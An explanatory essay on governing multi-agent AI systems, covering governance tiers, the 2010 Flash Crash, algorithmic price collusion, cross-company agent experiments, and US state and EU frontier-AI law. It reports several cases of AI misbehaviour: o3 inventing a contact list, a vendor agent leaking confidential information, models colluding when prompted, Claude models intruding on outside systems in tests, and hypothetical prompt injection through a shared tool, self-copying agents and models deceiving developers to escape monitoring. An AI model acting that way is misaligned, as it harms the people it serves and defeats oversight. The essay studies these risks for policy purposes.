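Amazon could step in because both sellers had accepted its terms. Agents from different companies often have less in common. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) sorts deployments of AI agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote the framework for the Australian government.

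In the first tier, one organization governs every agent. One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents their own computers and a shared chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it did not exist. The models came from different companies, but Sage ran them all, so it could have labeled each shared file with its author and source, or ended the search on the first day.

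In the second tier, several organizations' agents operate under agreed rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. Suppose thousands of shopping agents move their owners to whichever insurer is cheapest. One insurer cuts its price slightly, gains more customers than it can handle and raises the price again. The agents all move to the next insurer, where the same thing happens. No insurer can end the cycle by changing only its own program, but the marketplace could end it by requiring a delay before each switch or by slowing all switching when too many agents move at once. Each company still controls its own agents and can require a person to approve large commitments.

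In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet without common rules. Many of them may depend on the same free tool, such as a translation service, whose operator does not know who uses it. If an attacker hides instructions in the tool's output, agents at dozens of unrelated companies could follow them and pass them on. A company can treat all outside content as untrusted and limit what its agents can do. But it cannot force the tool's publisher to sign each release so that users can check where it came from, or force the public directory that lists the tool to remove it. These controls need shared infrastructure that nobody has the authority to impose.

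Reid and colleagues examine four practices that become harder from one tier to the next:

| Practice | One organization | Shared rules | Open internet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution: finding out who caused an outcome | The organization can record every step, though some outcomes have no single cause | Each company's records stop at its own boundary unless the companies share identities and a trusted log | Nobody can require agents to identify themselves, so one that cheats can return under a new name |
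| Authorization: making sure agents act only with permission | The organization can recheck permission before each important action | A company cannot reverse a mistaken deal on its own | If an agent copied itself, nobody could shut down every copy |
| Oversight: watching agents and intervening | Agents may act faster than people can review | Each company sees its own agents but not the overall pattern | Agents may start to communicate in ways people cannot read, and preventing this is nobody's job |
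| Evaluation: testing whether the system is fit for use | The organization can test all its agents together | A realistic test needs the other companies' cooperation | The other agents are unknown, may hide abilities, and keep changing after the test |

An authorization mistake is harder to reverse when it involves another company. Suppose a company lets an agent spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. A manager could cancel the order if the seller were another department of the same company, but with an outside seller, the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The company could have avoided this by making the agent recheck its limit before closing the deal, and the marketplace could have helped by adding a cooling-off period.

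The last column of the table is the most speculative, and Reid and colleagues present much of it as possibilities rather than forecasts. Some early evidence about identity comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. That averages about 88 agents per owner, although having many agents is not in itself a sign of fraud.

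Reid and colleagues also consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups. They found that, as of mid-2026, organizations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exceptions were coding tools that create helper agents for parts of a task. Companies mostly gave public-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. These findings are a good reason not to assume that the failures in the table are already common.

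However, a company can move into a higher tier without building anything. Reid and colleagues write that a company's own deployment decisions determine its tier, but they also warn that a customer may bring an agent to a service designed for people. The fictional airline deployed only one assistant, and its passengers supplied the other agents.

### The Flash Crash

Because connected AI agents are still new, the best evidence about interactions between companies comes from older software. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6%, according to the regulators' summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

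Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the collapse to a legitimate sale. A company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) puts the contracts' value at more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

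That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, were passing the same contracts to each other, so volume was high without the many buyers it usually indicates. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more.

A rule based on volume can turn this into a feedback loop. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders pass contracts back and forth until the count reaches 200,000, it sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have arrived. An automatic safeguard at the exchange, which did not require anyone to identify the company at fault, then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

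Chilton, who was a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In his account, arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the shock from one market to another. Later research suggests almost the opposite. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge adds that prices for the same stocks stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first.

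The disagreement affects the design of safeguards. A regulator might want to slow the links between markets if they spread the damage, but slowing them could make the next crash worse if the damage came from broken links.

Some participants may also have broken the rules. US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he did not intend to complete, although these orders probably could not have caused it. The crash is strong evidence that legitimate programs can amplify a shock across companies, but it may not be a pure case of a hazard with no faulty part.

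Language models could make such a crash deeper. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some agents sell when prices fall, as the researchers had observed a language model doing. With 400 of these agents, a crash the size of the one in 2010 grew from 9.2% to 17.3%, without any attacker. Real markets have safeguards and human traders that could change the result.

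### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures between agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goals. In *conflict*, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In *collusion*, they cooperate at someone else's expense.

The passengers' agents that held spare seats during the storm were in conflict, since each wanted the best flight for its owner. The booksellers' case is closer to miscoordination because, although they were rivals, neither gained anything from a price that no customer would pay. The distinction affects how to fix the problem. Better communication might have helped the booksellers, but it would also make collusion easier.

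German gas stations provide evidence of apparent collusion. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues that found margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competing stations. On a margin of 8 cents a liter, that would be about 3 cents more. The increase appeared only where every station in the market had adopted the software, so an inspector who studied one station's program could have missed it.

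The programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Suppose two stations face each other across a road, and each program tries out prices and keeps whichever earns its own station the most. If one station cuts its price, the other matches the cut within minutes, so both sell about as much as before for less money. If one raises its price, the other often follows, and both earn more.

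Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used the software, so they had to infer it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. This weakens the study, but it is still more convincing than a simulation because real drivers paid the higher prices.

In some experiments, language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Pierucci and colleagues argue that audits of single agents would miss this kind of collusion. In the experiments described next, however, no model colluded unless the researchers prompted it to.

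### Agents that work for different owners

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for different people or companies. The researchers, from Salesforce and several universities, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, contract negotiations and auctions. Each agent had its own documents, tools and login details in an isolated computing environment, and could reach the others only by message. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

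No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some repeated a calculation. An honest mistake at one company could therefore enter another company's records unchecked. Even when agents noticed a contradiction, they often did nothing useful about it. In one scenario, an escrow service, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, recorded conflicting tracking numbers and kept the money indefinitely instead of refunding it.

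Good results could also hide bad conduct. In a dispute over a service outage, the vendor's agent and the customer's agent filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

Many of these cases are interaction failures in which one agent was plainly at fault, as the vendor's agent was. The contract negotiations came closer to a bad result with no agent at fault, though the result was wasted money and hardly a safety problem. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, the two sides filed matching contracts even though a different deal could have left at least one of them better off without making the other worse off.

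Shared rules worked better than relying on agents to be careful. Checks happened when the system required them, for example when software compared two results and rejected them if they did not match. In sealed-bid auctions, dishonest bidders lost to honest ones because the highest authorized bid won automatically. These results support putting controls in the marketplace, as Reid and colleagues recommend for the second tier, but they offer less help on the open internet, where there may be no marketplace to enforce the rules.

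The companies, like the EAIR workplaces, were simulated, and Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures can occur, not how often they do. AI agents also did much of the labeling and may have missed some failures.

The results on collusion are hard to compare with the pricing experiments, because a buyer's agent making a few purchases has less opportunity to adapt to a rival's behavior than a pricing program that faces the same competitor every day. When the researchers encouraged collusion, some models took part in almost every market and others consistently refused, so collusion depends partly on which model is used.

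### Watching the whole system

Bank regulators have long dealt with the problem that individually safe firms can be unsafe as a group. In ordinary supervision, they check whether each bank could survive a shock. They also use *macroprudential supervision* to examine what would happen to the financial system if many banks responded to the shock at once.

Suppose ten banks each own $10 billion of the same bond, and each plans to sell half if the price falls by 5%. One bank's sale would lower the price by only another 1%, so the plan looks prudent to a supervisor who checks only that bank. If all ten sell, the price might fall by another 10%, and the sales meant to protect each bank would make all of them poorer.

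A macroprudential supervisor adds up what the banks own, maps which banks owe each other money, and tests them all against the same hypothetical crisis. It can then require banks to build up more capital in good times, so that fewer have to sell assets during a crisis.

An AI equivalent would need information that no single company has. Suppose a storm strands 1,000 passengers, and each passenger's agent reserves one seat with each of four airlines. Each airline sees 1,000 people holding one seat each, which is normal. Together, the agents hold 4,000 seats for 1,000 people. Only someone who could match passengers across airlines would know that 3,000 of those seats would be released.

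The cases so far suggest five things such a supervisor should be able to observe:

- the combined effect of many agents' actions, such as the number of seats held per passenger
- the rules by which programs respond to each other, such as the booksellers' multipliers
- the models, tools and sources of information that many agents share
- which agents act for the same owner
- failures and near misses that companies discover privately

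Shared information deserves as much attention as shared models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI traders traded a single asset alongside traders who acted at random. With accurate information, adding more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments each round, all claiming that the official estimate of that value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

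A supervisor who had tested the traders only with good information would have concluded that having more of them made the market safer. The experiment was close to a worst case, since each market used one family of models and every trader saw the same false comments. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen outside finance, but the result is a good reason for a supervisor to know where agents get their information.

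A supervisor who sees a problem also needs a way to stop it. Reid and colleagues propose *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that slow or pause activity when it passes a limit. They suggest keeping the limits for shared resources secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But secrecy would also make it hard for honest companies to know what to avoid. Pauses also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Freezing all reservations during the storm would free no seats and would strand passengers who needed only one.

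A pause on the open internet would have to cover several platforms at once, or the agents could move to one that was not paused. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has brought the operators together to arrange this, and that it is unclear what legal protection they would have if they interrupted one another's business.

The information could also be misused. A database of every company's pricing rules would help a supervisor find runaway loops, but if it leaked, the companies could use it to collude. Matching passengers across airlines would reveal a lot about where people travel. A supervisor could reduce these risks by collecting only totals where those are enough, such as the number of reservations made and released each hour. In the four-airline example, totals would show that something was wrong, but not whose agents were responsible.

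### Do existing rules already cover these hazards?

The objection that none of this requires special rules for AI is partly right, because companies are already subject to contracts, competition law and sector regulators.

Contracts are enough when someone with authority over the participants wants to prevent the harm. Amazon could have capped the booksellers' prices in its terms, and an airline can limit how long agents hold its seats. Contracts are much weaker when the companies benefit and someone else is harmed. Two gas stations have no reason to sign an agreement that lowers their profits, and their customers cannot negotiate one. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not object to higher prices either. On the open internet, the companies may have no contract with each other.

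Competition law protects outsiders. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with other sellers using pricing software. The law applied because people had agreed on a plan. If each company's program merely learns to match its rival's prices, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Competition law also does not cover most miscoordination, such as a pricing loop in which every participant loses.

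Financial regulators took almost five months to find out what had happened in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, even though they had detailed trading records. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to September 30. Sector regulators like these are the skeptic's best example, because they can demand trading records and exchanges can stop trading in seconds. A regulator with no right to see companies' records might never have found out what happened.

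A regulator also has to be responsible for the whole problem. An aviation regulator could perhaps order the four airlines to report how many seats agents hold, which would be simpler than creating a new AI supervisor. Oversight would be harder if the same agents were also reserving hotel rooms and rental cars, since each industry's regulator would see only part of the pattern. In the third tier, some companies might not be in a regulated industry.

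Reid and colleagues add that companies rarely share what they learn from failures, which is another gap that no company can close alone. They leave it to lawyers to decide whether existing law could fill such gaps, so their analysis does not prove that new laws are necessary. But for each gap they identify, a skeptic of new laws would need to name someone who already has both the information and the power to act.

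## How current laws combine the units

Laws written specifically for advanced AI give governments some information about individual developers but very little about what happens between companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists three American states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law is in force as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, like the one behind the airline's assistant, and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

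| Law | Trigger | Object examined | Duty-bearer | Control point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer's safety framework, risk assessments and in-house use of models | Developer | The developer's decision to release a model or use it widely in-house |
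| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus the developer's ownership | Developer | As in California, but a large developer must file a statement before it operates |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus internal controls, through a yearly audit | Developer | As in New York |
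| EU rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Supplying such a model; heavier duties if it poses "systemic risk" | The model's documentation, tests and risks | Model provider | The provider's release decision; the European Commission can also demand that it restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (dates below) | A sensitive use, or a safety role in a regulated product | The system before sale and while in use | System provider and deployer | The provider's decision to sell, and the person who oversees the system in use |

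The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies therefore can't rely on the original date.

### Training compute plus revenue

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that New York's RAISE Act originally required training to cost at least $100 million and also covered distilled models. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment dropped both features and adopted California's wording. Illinois used the same wording in a law its governor signed on July 6, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes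 as largely modeled on the California and New York laws.

All three states therefore identify "frontier developers" by training computation and, among them, "large frontier developers" by revenue. Three fictional companies show the effect:

| Largest training run | Revenue last year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $20 billion | All the duties |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $300 million | A few basic duties |
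| 5 × 10^25 operations | $20 billion | No duties |

The second company has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It also has to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine this company.

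The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The third company has no duties, however capable its model is. The threshold may also cover more models than legislators intended. According to Maldonado, the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test limits this effect, because small companies that exceed the threshold will have only the basic duties.

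Under the statutes, a developer must add the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations initially and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore counts as a frontier model. The statutes seem to exclude discarded runs, and they don't mention the computation used to produce synthetic data.

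In the airline example, only the developer would be covered. The vendor's fine-tuned version may count as a frontier model, because its total includes the computation from the original training. But under California's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount of computation, and the vendor used hardly any.

### Internal use and incident reports

In all three state laws, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a new model for its own engineers does not have to publish the report that accompanies a release. But a large developer's framework has to cover in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from in-house use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable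 schedule and inform the state, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
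- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

The first definition is so narrow that the theft of a frontier model would not be reportable if nobody had yet been harmed.

A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

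When Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, the intrusions seem to fit none of the four categories. They came close to the kind of cyberattack the laws describe, but apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

Most interaction hazards fall even further outside the definitions. Suppose trading agents from a hundred firms respond lawfully to a fall in prices and together reduce the value of shares by $50 billion. No agent has committed a crime, helped with a weapon or evaded control. The statutes also exclude losses in equity value from property damage. The crash would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk in any of the three states, although the loss is 50 times the $1 billion threshold.

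Reporting deadlines differ more than definitions do. New York and Illinois require a large developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The public will learn little from these reports because they are exempt from public records laws. California will publish anonymized totals every year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York will do the same starting in 2028, and Illinois in 2029.

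### Who checks the developer

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office in the state's financial regulator. The amendment also adds registration requirements (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. For a private company, the statement includes its main owners. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. The office's power to add reporting requirements could matter more, because it lets the office ask about things the legislature overlooked, without a new statute.

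Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require supervised reading at its offices and restrict note-taking. The audit must examine internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. Auditors should therefore be able to answer some questions that Carlucci and colleagues could not settle from public documents, such as who is in charge of a particular safeguard.

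The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. State officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets. The audit's main limitation is that it tests compliance. The law requires a framework to describe how the developer handles certain risks but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

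The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that no other American AI law required an outside audit. In September, California passed two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations and the other requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) says that the verification organizations can assess both AI models and systems. The trade association Business Software Alliance objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

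When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one of his objections was that it did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. SB 53 does not either, but it is easier to defend because its duties are lighter and it mainly requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

### How the EU divides duties

EU law spreads duties across more of the supply chain. A provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

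The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In doing so, it may consider the number of users as well as technical features, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The EU's trigger can therefore partly reflect how widely people use a model, unlike the American compute threshold.

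In EU AI law, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from a highly capable model, although the term suggests hazards that cross company boundaries. According to Maldonado, the EU's code of practice for these models narrows it to four categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harm from bad interactions among thousands of modestly capable agents would usually not fit any of them.

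Duties for high-risk systems fall on deployers as well as providers. The provider must manage the system's risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs, and report serious incidents. None of the three American frontier laws imposes comparable duties on a company that only uses someone else's model.

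### When modifying a model creates a new provider

A vendor that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a new one. The AI Act does not specify how large a change is needed, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest an indicative threshold, met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

Suppose the airline's developer trained its model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the vendor fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^21. That is 0.002% of the original amount, so the vendor does not become a model provider. To become one, it would have to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take about 24,000 chips 30 days at the speed assumed in the earlier calculation of training compute.

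If the vendor neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The cutoff is then 15 times lower, and about 1,600 chips could reach it in a month. A vendor that used 10^25 operations would be a provider if the developer kept its figures secret, but not if the developer published them.

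A vendor that does cross the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, although the full duties apply if the new model poses systemic risk. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork about models they barely altered. But the threshold depends on the effort put into a change rather than its effect, so the stranger who removed a model's refusals would fall far below it.

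The Act treats changes to systems differently. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on one, substantially modifying one, or giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. The airline could do the last of these without training a model, by having its customer service assistant rank job applicants.

### The airline under two regimes

Assume that the airline's developer is large enough for every duty in California, and that its model poses systemic risk under EU law. The main failures would then be treated as follows:

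| Failure | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the developer's model | The framework covers security; the developer reports the theft if someone is hurt | The model provider must protect the model and report serious incidents |
| The developer's in-house agent deceives staff to escape monitoring | The framework covers the risk; the developer reports the deception if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Examined if the model is on the market, but less clearly if the developer only uses it in-house |
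| Fine-tuning teaches the assistant to promise forbidden refunds | Missed | Missed, although passengers must know they are dealing with AI |
| The airline raises the assistant's limit from $400 to $40,000 | Missed | Missed |
| The airline uses the assistant to rank job applicants, and it rejects good ones unfairly | Missed | Examined under the high-risk rules once they apply |
| Passengers' agents fill flights with seats they will not use | Missed | Missed |

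Some of these omissions are deliberate. SB 53 addresses catastrophes and leaves problems like a wrongly promised refund to consumer law. Maldonado argues that frontier laws should stay focused on exceptional risks, while other laws deal with discrimination and data misuse. Several states already have such laws for particular uses, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions.

The last row is harder to justify as a division of labor. Other laws might apply to each airline or each agent's developer, but under the table's two regimes no official would receive the combined number of seats.

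### Models are easier to regulate than actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the action that follows. It also separates access control, which limits the data a program can read, from *action control*, which applies when an agent acts and limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do.

The distinction helps explain the gaps in the airline table. Before the assistant pays a passenger $40,000, its model might write that the passenger deserves compensation. The assistant then decides on an amount and sends an instruction to the payment software. Under either regime, an official could learn a lot about how the developer tested the model, but no one would be required to check whether this payment was within the assistant's authority or whether another agent had already paid.

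The AI Act covers actions in high-risk uses by requiring that a person be able to oversee the system and that its logs record what it did. But Gardhouse and colleagues pointed out that duties under the Act may not increase with an agent's tools and permissions. An agent that can delete a company's customer records might not count as high-risk, while one that only recommends job applicants probably would.

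Legislatures should not regulate a $400 voucher when the airline itself will bear the cost, because companies already have good reasons to limit what their agents spend. This argument is less convincing when an agent's actions mostly affect outsiders, or when a payment is harmful only if four other agents have made one too.

### Proposals in Congress and beyond

Most proposed federal laws would keep the developer as the main unit. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states, according to Maldonado. DLA Piper says the federal government would license independent verification organizations, which large developers would hire to audit them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

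*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter system. It would cover a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. A startup that met both thresholds would have all the duties, even with almost no customers. Under the state laws, it would have only the basic duties until its revenue passed $500 million, and by then it might have used a dangerous model in-house for years.

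ARI would have government examiners check whether each developer follows its published framework, as in Illinois, and whether the framework meets minimum federal standards, which could only become stricter. Examiners would test models and inspect the company's practices, in an arrangement based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. In-house use would count as deployment, and developers would report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research. Private verifiers could take over some of the compliance work later, but ARI says no healthy market for them exists yet.

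The government could also halt a model's development or use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models, based on unspecified criteria. If so, the government is controlling releases without a published standard that developers could plan for.

AEI's report recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. ARI's plan to review its standards regularly would partly address this problem, but officials would still have to decide what counts as adequate safety in a field where experts disagree.

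Others would base the trigger on capability. Maldonado wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a capability-based definition of frontier models. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Such a trigger would cover capable models that used little computation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection about discouraging tests would apply. Government testing would help, provided that the government could identify which models to test before it knew their capabilities.

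A federal law might not replace the state laws. Under ARI's plan, complying with federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, but states could still set stricter requirements. A large developer might then have to satisfy federal examiners and meet any additional reporting rules that New York's new office adopted.

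## Where control and accountability should attach

Whether Congress or the states write the rules, they must decide who can prevent or stop a harm (*control*) and who must explain it, repair the damage and pay for it (*accountability*). Control and accountability often belong with different people or organizations. A pharmacist may be the only person who can stop a wrong label from reaching a patient, but the pharmacist's salary will not cover a large lawsuit. The pharmacy's insurer can pay the patient even though it could not have prevented the mistake.

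### What control requires

Controlling a hazard requires the authority and means to act, timely feedback, an accurate picture of the process being controlled, and enough time to notice, decide and act before the hazard causes a loss.

Suppose an AI agent at a bank can empty an account in four minutes. An alert reaches the fraud team after one minute, someone takes eight minutes to read it, and freezing the account takes another minute. The team has the authority, feedback and knowledge, but it acts six minutes too late. The bank would have to move the control point, for example by having software freeze the account automatically or requiring approval before the first transfer.

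Ashby's list also included a goal. A marketplace might meet all four conditions above and still let prices rise, because it earns a share of each sale. Accountability can change that, since a company that has to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. But making a company pay for a harm it cannot influence shifts the loss without reducing it.

### The problem of many hands

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as an arrangement in which someone explains their actions to a forum, such as a court or regulator, which can then impose consequences. The forum first has to find the right party. Thompson (1980) described why this is difficult in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. Political theorists call this difficulty the *problem of many hands*.

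Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies two tests to each person involved. Their action must be a cause of the outcome, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Suppose the five customer service agents with a $40 cap belonged to five contractors, and each paid the same customer $10. Removing any one payment would have kept the total at $40, within the cap, so every contractor is a cause. If a sixth contractor also pays $10, the total is $60, and removing one payment still leaves $50. Each contractor can then argue that its payment made no difference. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. A payment still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had the surplus payment not been made.

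The contractors have a better defense under the second test. Ignorance excuses a contractor that could not see the other payments, unless that ignorance was deliberate or negligent. All six could therefore have caused the overspending without being to blame for it. But if they knew that customers often complained to several contractors at once, a court might decide that they should have asked about other payments.

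Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how an organization works and change it when necessary. If the structure later fails, everyone knows who should have fixed it. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is hard because much of the best information comes from friendly insiders. METR faces the same difficulty at Anthropic.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires something similar within a company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that model providers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements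 should fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' public documents, but they don't let a provider appoint someone to oversee its competitors.

### Blaming the nearest person

When many people contribute to an accident, the person closest to it often gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little power to control. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from its designers.

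One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The pilots also could not feel each other's movements through the controls. At the worst stage of the fall, lowering the nose brought back a stall warning that had stopped, so the correct response seemed to make things worse.

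Elish argues that responsibility had not followed control, though she does not claim that the pilots were blameless. An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command "the final authority" over the aircraft, even though software does most of the flying. An autopilot can meet its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So if the handover goes wrong, the software counts as having worked correctly, and only the pilot can have failed.

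After the death in Tempe, the city's police chief quickly said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the operator might face charges. That was before federal investigators had published anything about the software or Uber's management.

A company could create a crumple zone by having one employee approve 1,200 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour shift. The employee would have only 24 seconds to review each decision but would have signed off on every mistake. The four conditions for control can help identify such arrangements. If the reviewer lacks the time or information to catch an error, the employer should answer for it, even if a more alert person might have noticed.

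### How far each company can see

Companies can also take the blame for things they do not control. Each usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*. As a result, often no company knows enough to assess an AI product's risks.

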